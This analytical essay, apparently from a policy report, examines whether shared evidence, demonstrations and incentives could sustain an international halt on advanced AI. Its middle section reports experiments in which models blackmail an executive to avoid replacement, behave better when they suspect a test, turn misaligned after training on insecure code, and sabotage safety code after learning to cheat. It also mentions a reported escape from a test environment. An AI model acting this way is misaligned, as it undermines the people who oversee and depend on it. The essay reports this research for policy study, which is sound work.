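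Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has gone further. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Two participants, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, are also senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Adler described similar links between American and Soviet strategists, but these scientists cannot bind their governments.

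Washington and Beijing no longer both back any of the main official scientific bodies on AI, but shared reports may still have some effect. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion in July whose participants noted that the international report's risk categories appear in Chinese AI law. The participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of AGI. China could adopt the categories without adopting anyone's estimate of how likely each risk is.

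### Slow reports and private evidence

The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each assessment cycle, which is too slow for AI. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that length doubles every six months, systems will be able to complete tasks four times as long when an assessment is a year old, and about 4,000 times as long after six years.

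Even annual reports fall behind events. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and wrote that AI could not yet act independently for as long as loss of control would require. The UN panel's report came out 20 days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. A government relying on these reports would not have known about that incident, though the incident did not show that either report was wrong.

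Publishing more often could help a scientific panel keep up with AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed reports every six months and special ones on urgent topics, with drafts released before the full consultation. The UN panel plans shorter briefs between its annual reports, but loss of control is not among the first topics it has named, which include the environment and child safety. Faster reports also get less scrutiny. The IPCC's long cycle leaves time for extensive review, while the UN panel wrote its first report in about three months. A halt would make it easier to keep reports current, because the most capable systems would change more slowly.

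Publishing faster won't help if the panel can't see the evidence. British scientists discovered the ozone hole with a ground-based instrument in Antarctica, and other countries could check the result. But the most important evidence about AI comes from models that companies have not released. The United Nations report notes that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues also complained that outsiders see little of how companies manage risks internally.

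The ozone technology panel appointed engineers from the companies, despite their commercial interest in the conclusions, because they knew which substitutes worked. An AI panel could similarly include company researchers and publish their interests, or rely on trusted evaluators with access to models' internal workings. Beijing would probably believe findings about an American model only if Chinese experts were among the evaluators, and Washington would need American experts among those evaluating Chinese models.

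### Consensus and disagreement

Experts who must agree on a text tend to settle for what the most cautious of them will accept. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out the possibility that ice sheets would flow faster, because scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. Readers could easily miss this caveat. The next assessment included some of this effect and gave higher figures.

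Consensus statements on AI have been hard to use because they are vague. A risk of "uncertain likelihood" could be 0.5% or 30%. A state that would stay in a halt only if it put the risk at about 11% or more, like the one with a *C* of 1.5 in the earlier examples, could accept everything in the International AI Safety Report and still not know whether to stay.

Panels could instead publish each member's probability, anonymously if necessary. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report already includes forecasts of AI capabilities, so putting numbers on uncertain judgements isn't foreign to it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* goes further and reports experts' estimates for 24 risks. Even with cost-effective precautions, they put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them, including dangerous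 capabilities. (The five also include unemployment and inequality, so the experts evidently meant something much broader than extinction.)

Publishing the spread of experts' estimates would show a government whether its own estimate was unusual, but it would also let the government pick the one it liked best. A panel could reduce that temptation by asking members to explain their numbers, which would show whether they disagreed about the evidence or had started from different assumptions.

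In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar exercise, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read and debated each other's arguments for weeks. Afterwards, the median worried participant gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic about 0.1%. The organisers found that the two groups mostly understood each other's arguments but had different basic expectations about how the world works. Aumann's theorem does not apply to people whose starting beliefs differ this much. These volunteers did not represent any country and still failed to converge, so a panel of government nominees is unlikely to converge through discussion alone.

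Experts with very different views of the overall danger from AI might still agree on how much a particular result should change those views. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) proposes a common method they could use to grade studies. Reviewers rate each study on three kinds of validity and classify it as speculative if it fails any of them. Otherwise, the ratings determine whether it counts as weak or strong evidence for or against a part of the loss-of-control argument.

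A panel could agree how strongly a finding would count as evidence before the results arrived, as governments could before an incident. Suppose its members agree that a certain finding would be 20 times as likely if alignment is very hard as if it isn't. One government starts with a 2% estimate that alignment is very hard, and another starts with 20%. If the finding occurs, they should move to 29% and 83%. The earlier figures put the risk from a race at 40% if alignment is very hard and 4% if it isn't. The sceptic's overall estimate of that risk therefore rises from about 5% to 14%, and the other government's from 11% to 34%. Their estimates are further apart than before, but the sceptic's is now above the 11% threshold, so both governments want the halt.

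A finding that powerful may be hard to identify in advance. Participants in the 2023 project looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the two groups together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

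## Can a demonstration convince a sceptical government?

A government that distrusts a panel's conclusions may still trust what its own engineers have seen. A demonstration is an experiment or test staged or shared so that others can see a danger for themselves. It lets a sceptical government repeat the work, change the conditions and rule out a trick, whereas accepting a scientific report requires believing the people who wrote it.

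### What makes a demonstration persuasive

A sceptical government will want to know what the researchers predicted before they started. Suppose they show a model misbehaving in a test, a result that is certain if alignment is very hard and has a 5% chance of happening by accident if it isn't. A government that starts with a 20% estimate that alignment is very hard should raise it to 83%. But if it suspects that the researchers ran 20 tests and showed only the one where the model misbehaved, it should raise its estimate only to 28%, because 20 tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one such accident even if alignment isn't very hard. Researchers can remove this suspicion by announcing in advance the test, the number of attempts and the result that would count against their claim.

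The sceptical government's own experts also need to replicate the result. They learn little if they reuse the original software and data, because they would repeat any mistakes those contain. They may be unable to report their findings honestly if their government has already decided what it wants to hear.

Finally, the small test must be clearly relevant to the large danger. A government may accept that a test was honest and still deny that today's models are evidence about superintelligence. If it sees only a one-in-ten chance that the test is relevant, its estimate of the danger would rise from 20% to roughly 26%, however carefully the researchers worked. For AI, this is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody can safely build the system whose behaviour is in dispute.

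### Nuclear winter

Scientists could not test the effects of a nuclear war by experiment either, so they modelled them. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from the fighting. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war put 225 million tons of smoke into the air and kept land temperatures below freezing for about three months. The same year, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow found a similar effect with a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere.

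A secret CIA assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), found that the Soviet work, which had seemed to be independent confirmation, came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. It also found that the early American figures had greatly exaggerated the smoke. The Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016) recounts that Aleksandrov had studied the subject on American supercomputers. A calculation that a Cray computer could do in about eight minutes took 40 hours in Moscow.

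The argument was mostly about assumptions. The amount of smoke could vary by a factor of ten or more, and reasonable guesses about the particles gave anything from a slight haze to near-darkness. The analysts thought no one could be confident until large fires had been measured, but Moscow had not approved any fire experiments. A government that uses a finding as propaganda has a reason to avoid testing it further, and the analysts reported that Soviet scientists admitted errors privately while insisting in public that the matter was settled.

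The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 provided a partial test of nuclear winter theory. Sagan, its best-known advocate, had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, but the smoke stayed too low to do so, and Sagan later acknowledged the mistake. The episode did not refute nuclear winter, because oil well fires differ from burning cities, but it gave doubters a failed prediction to cite.

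Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, argue that the theory of nuclear winter survived. In much better models from 2007 and 2019, 150 million tons of soot brought freezing summers to much of the northern hemisphere. The amount of soot is an input to these models, so they do not settle how much would reach the upper atmosphere.

Robock and colleagues also credit the theory with helping to end the arms race. President Reagan said in 1985 that a nuclear winter was possible, and Mikhail Gorbachev later called the joint evidence "a great stimulus to us". The world's nuclear arsenal has since shrunk to less than a sixth of its size. But Robock worked on the theory himself, and both leaders had other reasons to cut weapons.

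In 1984 the CIA expected the theory of nuclear winter to cause no change in Soviet forces, partly because Soviet leaders could see no sign that it had changed American ones. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that a nuclear winter was possible, and argued that this strengthened the case for its existing plans, including missile defence. The CIA's analysts predicted that if the theory clashed with Soviet war plans, officials would demand "exceptionally high standards of scientific proof". A government that wanted superintelligence might treat evidence of misalignment in the same way.

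### The Joint Verification Experiment

A later US-Soviet demonstration dealt with a narrower dispute. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the two governments disagreed about how to check compliance, and the United States had not ratified it. American officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves and accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed such accusations on a failure to allow for geology. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. If that added 0.4 to an explosion's magnitude, a legal 150-kiloton test would look like a test of about 450 kilotons.

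In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb and calculated the size of the blast from the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements. The two sides also exchanged data on earlier explosions, which helped seismologists to correct for the effect of the rock on their readings. A 1990 protocol allowed both methods, and the treaty finally came into force that year.

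This experiment came close to meeting all the conditions. The two sides agreed on the procedure beforehand, each side's experts handled their own instruments, and the explosions were of the kind in dispute, so nobody had to extrapolate from a small danger to a large one. The White House drew its conclusion sooner than the scientists did, announcing on the day of the second test that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and should allow Moscow to accept it (Reagan Library, 1988).

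Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet delegation's technical leader, thought the main result was the chance to meet American nuclear physicists, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*, an archived account of cooperation between Soviet and American laboratories. That may be true, but meeting them could not have corrected the seismic estimates.

The experiment showed that each government could detect a violation, and neither had to change its mind about the danger of nuclear weapons. In an AI version, Chinese and American inspectors might try to find a training run that the host had hidden in a data centre. Success would reassure a state that fears AI but suspects its rival of cheating. It would do less for a government that doubts the danger and holds back only for fear of being caught. A demonstration of misalignment might change that government's mind, but it would not show whether a rival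 was cheating.

### Experiments on misaligned AI

Researchers have staged several demonstrations of misalignment since 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere had 16 leading models handle email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers released their code, so a sceptical government could repeat the test and change the scenario. The DeepSeek result would also make it harder for Beijing to blame such behaviour on American carelessness.

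The main criticism is that the set-up was artificial. The researchers acknowledged that they had left the model few other ways to achieve its goal and had put the compromising facts right in front of it. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming AI with 1970s claims that apes had learned language. They argued that both relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on careful controls.

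Models can also notice that they are being tested. When Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This suggests that staged tests understate the danger. But if researchers counted bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment and good behaviour as evidence that the model had noticed the test, no result could count in favour of safety, and a sceptic could reasonably object. Researchers could respond by agreeing beforehand how to judge whether a model had noticed, and by counting good behaviour as reassuring in runs where it seemed not to have noticed. This would only partly solve the problem, because a model can notice a test without writing that down.

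Jan Betley and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on questions the researchers had selected, while the unaltered model never did. The rate was about 6% on questions they had fixed in advance, and that gap shows why a sceptic should ask for predictions before the experiment. The model did not become misaligned when they trained it on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

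The same experiment produced a weaker effect in an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and other researchers have since reproduced it in models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Chinese experts could therefore run the whole experiment on Chinese models without American help. An official could still reply that no sensible developer would train a model that way.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to normal practice in November 2025. They trained a model on programming tasks from the company's own training, choosing tasks that allowed cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. The researchers had first shown it documents describing ways to cheat, so the set-up was still partly artificial.

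Together, these experiments are good evidence that training can produce misaligned behaviour nobody intended, but weaker evidence that such behaviour would survive the best safety methods in a far more capable system. A government that doubts that today's results carry over to such a system could accept all of them and barely change its estimate of the risk from superintelligence.

### Joint testing

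Government institutes can do some of this work together. In a trial in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on one of Meta's open models and found that small differences in procedure changed the scores. Two governments that ran the same test separately could therefore get different results and suspect each other of bad faith. Agreeing on the procedure first would remove this reason for suspicion.

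China is outside the network of institutes, and even allied institutes depend on the companies' consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Without a company's consent, an institute can examine the internals of open models only.

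### The METR redactions

METR, an independent evaluator, had much more access to a company than most outsiders get. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

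They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. This evidence is relevant to disputes about timing, because if AI is speeding up AI development, governments may have less time to agree on a halt than they think.

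The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic removed it because it "could accelerate other AI developers", and the remaining evidence is less convincing. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the evaluators put the pace of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When they included models from every developer, they got 1.4. A sceptic with only the public figures could defend the view that very little has changed.

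METR's evaluators had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether their conclusions depended on them. They published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much was withheld, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence means, and a demonstration is supposed to make such trust unnecessary. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

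The omissions can change a reader's impression. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company thought it plausible in the private version that AI had more than doubled that speed. METR saw the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

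Secrecy weakens reassuring claims too. Anthropic attributed a sudden jump in its models' abilities to human researchers rather than to AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence for this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

The dilemma arises because evidence of danger is often also evidence of capability. To prove that AI is speeding up its research, a company may have to reveal which methods worked. Evidence of bad behaviour may be easier to share. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claims about misalignment, and Anthropic redacted nothing. But the review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report, so the reviewers had fewer secrets to reveal.

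Anthropic refused to show the full assessment even to a friendly legislature. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, turned down a request from a committee of the British parliament on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. In the United States, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) urged Congress to subpoena the report.

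Byrne's solution works for parliaments because they do not build AI. It would not work for the Chinese government, which could pass a confidential copy to Chinese developers.

### When learning about a rival speeds up a race

Revealing capabilities does not always make a race worse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each starts with a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. Only the winner deploys the technology, and the chance that deployment avoids disaster equals the winner's level of safety.

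The race also has a degree of decisiveness, *m*, which measures how much a lead in performance matters:

Leader's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*m* × lead in performance</sup>)

If *m* is 0, luck alone decides the winner. If *m* is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, even the slightest lead decides the race. The table shows this extreme case when both states know each other's capability and greatly dislike losing (an "enmity" of 0.9 out of 1).

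| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 89% |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% |

A leader that knows it is far ahead can take every precaution without losing its lead, but if it learns that its rival is close behind, it skips some to stay in front.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with a race in which each state knows only its own capability. Averaged over the possible capability gaps, openness is safer when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. In their illustration, the two races are equally dangerous when *m* is about 6.

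The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use fit their argument only loosely. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and they hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and avoided provoking a race. In the late 1950s, Soviet boasts about long-range missiles led the United States to build far more of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if Moscow had proved its claims, but Moscow could not have proved them because they were false. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had 40.

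For AI, the worry is that the evidence could make a lead look more decisive. If Washington proved to Beijing that AI speeds up AI research, Beijing might conclude that a lead is worth more than it had thought, and that the gap of about six months estimated earlier is small enough to close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states already know how dangerous the technology is, so their model leaves out the main benefit of a demonstration. Roussel and colleagues' model can include it. Suppose a state is as capable as its rival and has a *C* of 1, and technological uncertainty (σ) is 0.2. Its *C* is above the cooperation threshold of 0.76, so it keeps a mutual pause. A demonstration then convinces it that catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, which raises its *C* to 1.5, but also that superintelligence is easier to reach, which lowers σ to 0.1. The threshold rises to 1.59, which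 is above the state's new *C*, so it leaves the halt even though it is more afraid than before. The demonstration would have strengthened the halt if it had raised *C* without changing σ.

### Sharing results without methods

The simplest way to demonstrate the risk without giving away capabilities is to use models that offer a rival nothing new. Beijing can learn about misalignment from Betley and colleagues' experiment on an open Chinese model, but almost nothing about how to build stronger AI. Because such models are old or small, however, they provide weaker evidence of the large danger.

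Governments could set up a secure joint facility to show what happens in the strongest models. The sceptical government's experts would choose the tests, watch them run and leave with only the results that both sides had agreed to release. The 1990 protocol on nuclear tests provided for something similar, with devices that kept the visitors' cables from picking up other information about the weapon. AI secrets are harder to contain, because a visitor can remember an idea. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what the company had removed.

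The visitors might instead see only the output of a sealed machine. Under the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996, American, Russian and international experts designed equipment that would measure a nuclear warhead's material behind a barrier and show only a green or red light. The owner had to be sure that the equipment leaked no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to show green. The designers made progress on both problems, but the governments never put the system into routine use.

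In an AI version, the sceptic's experts could write test scenarios that the developer had not seen, and the machine would output only how often the model misbehaved. They could also bring two models of their own, one ordinary and one trained to misbehave, and submit these and the developer's model without labels. If the machine's results distinguished their two models, they would have good reason to trust its result for the developer's. They still could not investigate the cause of any misbehaviour or follow up a surprising answer. The method would suit measuring misbehaviour much better than producing an estimate like METR's of Anthropic's pace, which relied on interviews and internal records that a machine could not easily reduce to a single number.

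## Is agreement about the danger enough to sustain a halt, and is it necessary?

Even if joint reports and demonstrations convinced every government of the same danger in AI, a halt could still fail, because a government that fears catastrophe may doubt that its own restraint would prevent one. A halt could also hold without this agreement if governments that doubted the danger had other reasons to comply.

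### Why shared fear may not stop a race

Tan makes the most pessimistic case in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He uses the model behind the saviour premium, in which building AGI costs *I*, an aligned AGI is worth *V* and a misaligned one costs both competing states *D*. Suppose the states agree about *D* and about *p*, the chance of alignment, and that the state that comes second keeps a share *S* of the prize. Then:

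Expected result of deploying first = (1 − *S*) × *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *I*

Expected result of coming second = *S* × *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D*

Both lines contain the expected loss from misalignment, (1 − *p*) × *D*. A state deciding whether to go first subtracts the second line from the first, and the loss cancels out:

Gain from deploying first = (1 − 2*S*) × *p* × *V* − *I*

Suppose *I* is 1, *p* is 80% and the winner takes everything. A state then prefers deploying first to coming second if AGI is worth more than 1.25, whether *D* is 10 or 10,000. If AGI is worth 3 and *D* is 10, the first to deploy expects to lose 0.6 and the other expects to lose 2. Both therefore rush to deploy, though neither would lose anything if both held back. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". It covers AGI values between 1.25 and 3.75 when *D* is 10, and between 1.25 and 26.25 when *D*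 is 100.

Tan argues that fear works better against nuclear war than against an AGI race, because a country that doesn't launch a first nuclear strike can expect to survive. Holding back in his AGI race doesn't protect a state in this way, since he assumes that its rival will deploy AGI.

A halt is supposed to provide that protection. Suppose a state would lose nothing if nobody deployed, but isn't sure what its rival will do. If AGI is worth 3 and *D* is 10, the state keeps the halt as long as it puts the chance of its rival deploying below 30%. If *D* is 100, it keeps the halt as long as that chance is below 93%. If it is certain that its rival will deploy, it deploys too, however large *D* is. Agreement about a grave danger therefore makes a halt much more stable, but only if each government thinks the other might keep it.

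### Restraint that a rival can see and answer

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any moment, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of the top speed of AI development. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Firms that "pace" keep their AI level with safety research and run no risk.

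Whether the firms race or pace depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens them if they race. Racing is the only stable outcome if the hazard is below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), and pacing is the only one if it is above (1 − *g*) × α. Either can be stable between those values.

For example, let *g* be 0.5, α be 2 and β be 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If both firms race, their profits grow by 0.5 more per unit of time than under pacing, so a hazard below 0.5 isn't worth slowing down for. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up twice as much growth, because the rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down, so it will slow down only if the hazard is above 1.

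The firms agree about the danger throughout, but in the middle range their agreement doesn't determine whether they race or pace. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing together about 0.34. But a leader whose rival will race regardless gets 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races and both firms end up with the outcome they like less.

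The firms must also be able to see each other's progress. Suppose each firm's new models stay hidden for a while, and each firm responds to a discovered breach by racing forever. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before the response begins. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3. Delays are measured in multiples of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

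| Hazard | Stable outcomes if progress is visible | Longest delay at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing only | Any |

Greater shared fear can therefore make up for some secrecy. The hazards in the example are very high because it makes progress extremely profitable, with each unit of capability multiplying a firm's own profits by about seven. A hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster per unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, as METR's have, could shorten the delay.

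Two assumptions explain most of the difference between Fudenberg and Koh's model and Tan's. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the risk depends on the most advanced AI in existence, so a leader that slows down reduces the risk for everyone, whereas in Tan's, somebody will deploy anyway, so one state's restraint doesn't reduce the risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also watch and respond to each other, while Tan's game ends with the first deployment, before anyone can respond.

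Which model fits better may depend on how close the rivals are to superintelligence. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI. But once a lagging state learns that its rival is close to AGI, he expects it to rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. A halt well short of that point would keep both states in the calmer phase.

Agreement can also come too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that is already ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause. If it is far enough ahead, firms prefer to keep racing rather than wait for safety research to catch up, even if they see the danger clearly.

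All of this assumes that both firms estimate the hazard to be the same. If one firm put it below 0.5, that firm would race whatever the other did, so a single sceptic could end the pacing.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people who agree about a danger will act together to avoid it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips, the first ten for €0.10 each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip bought earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. The players could announce how many chips they intended to buy, but the announcements were not binding.

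When the players knew that the threshold was 150, eight of the ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than promised, so everyone in the group suffered the loss. When the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

Cooperation collapsed when a computerised wheel was going to pick the number of chips, between 100 and 200, that a group needed to buy to avoid catastrophe. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to reach even the lowest possible one, and the other four also suffered the catastrophe. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups bought 77 chips on average, about half as many as groups that knew it. Players facing only this uncertainty had proposed higher targets than those who knew the threshold, but 82% of them bought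 fewer chips than they had pledged.

The payoffs explain the collapse. If the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That saves each player €0.15 on average, and the chip also earns each player €0.05. The buyer therefore gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, while the group gains €2, so each player wants the others to buy the chips. With a known threshold of 150, by contrast, a player who withholds one chip at the last moment makes everyone, including themselves, lose the full €15.

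By the same arithmetic, players should cooperate if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups out of ten made themselves completely safe. When it lay between 140 and 160, none avoided catastrophe. (The results for the known threshold and for the widest range match those from 2012, so they may come from the same groups.)

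Other experiments had broadly similar results. In Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues' *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2015), every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and uncertainty generally did harm. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), groups of six played for ten rounds, so players could respond to what others had done. The threshold could be anywhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $108 and $132, which improved their cooperation, but not reliably. Learning only that it was between $84 and $156 did not help. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so even a vague warning is useful.

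These players agreed about the danger because they all knew the same odds and losses, but most groups still failed when they didn't know where the danger began. Governments are in the same position with AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training it would take to produce a particularly dangerous system, which is one reason they set their limit low.

Suppose two governments agree that one of the next 100 advances in AI will be catastrophic, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Both value the loss from catastrophe at 10 and the gain from taking one step alone at 0.2. The next step carries a 1% risk, or an expected loss of 0.1, so either government would take it. If they could narrow the range to the next ten steps, the expected loss would rise to 1 and neither would. A joint scientific body might therefore do more to sustain a halt by narrowing down where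 the danger begins than by persuading governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they think.

The experiments are an imperfect match for AI. Students risking a few euros may behave differently from governments risking everyone's lives, and the players couldn't inspect or punish each other. Success in the experiments also required many people to contribute, whereas a single state could build superintelligence. The closest parallels are the two groups that were each ruined by one player.

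When the danger is unknown, a treaty can partly compensate by setting a precise limit on training runs, such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But a run slightly over the limit probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe wouldn't keep countries within it. The other members would have to penalise the violator. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol, which make a country lose more than it gains by staying out. Such penalties can work even if the country doesn't fear the danger.

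### Benefits and penalties for doubters

Roussel and colleagues' model gives an idea of how large an inducement a state that doubts the danger would need to stay in a halt. The table shows what a state would gain by racing while an equally capable rival paused, as a share of the value of winning safely. A benefit for staying in the halt, or a penalty for leaving, would have to be at least that large.

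| What the doubter believes | If racing alone wins 68% of the time | If it wins 82% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk of a catastrophe half as bad as winning is good | 3% | 13% |
| 3% risk of a catastrophe 1.5 times as bad as winning is good | 13% | 26% |
| No risk | 18% | 32% |

A small penalty would be enough to keep a government with mild doubts about the danger in the halt, but a government that sees no danger would have to face a penalty worth 18% of the value of winning. That could be an enormous sum if it expects the winner to dominate the world. The penalty would have to be twice as large if the government also thought it had only a 50% chance of being caught.

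MIRI proposes rewards for joining the coalition and punishments for staying out. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work, and poorer members would get technical help and have some of their costs paid. Non-members would face trade restrictions, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The import ban would also protect companies inside the coalition from foreign competitors that spend less on safety, so those companies would have less reason to lobby against joining.

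The strongest measure is to deny non-members AI chips. American companies design most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. China is trying to reproduce the whole chain, but MIRI describes its progress as slow. A coalition of China, the United States and their close allies could keep everyone else from making the best chips, while the chips outsiders already owned wore out or became obsolete. A government with few chips could then dismiss the danger and still be unable to build superintelligence, at least until better algorithms reduced the number it needed.

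Rewards, trade penalties and chip denial can therefore work however much states disagree about how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be. They are weakest against a state that expects to gain a great deal by winning the AI race and already has the means to win. MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and hopes that their dependence on trade with the United States and China would persuade them. This trade pressure gives the coalition little leverage over the United States or China. If one of the two came to doubt the danger, the other would have to restrain it almost alone.

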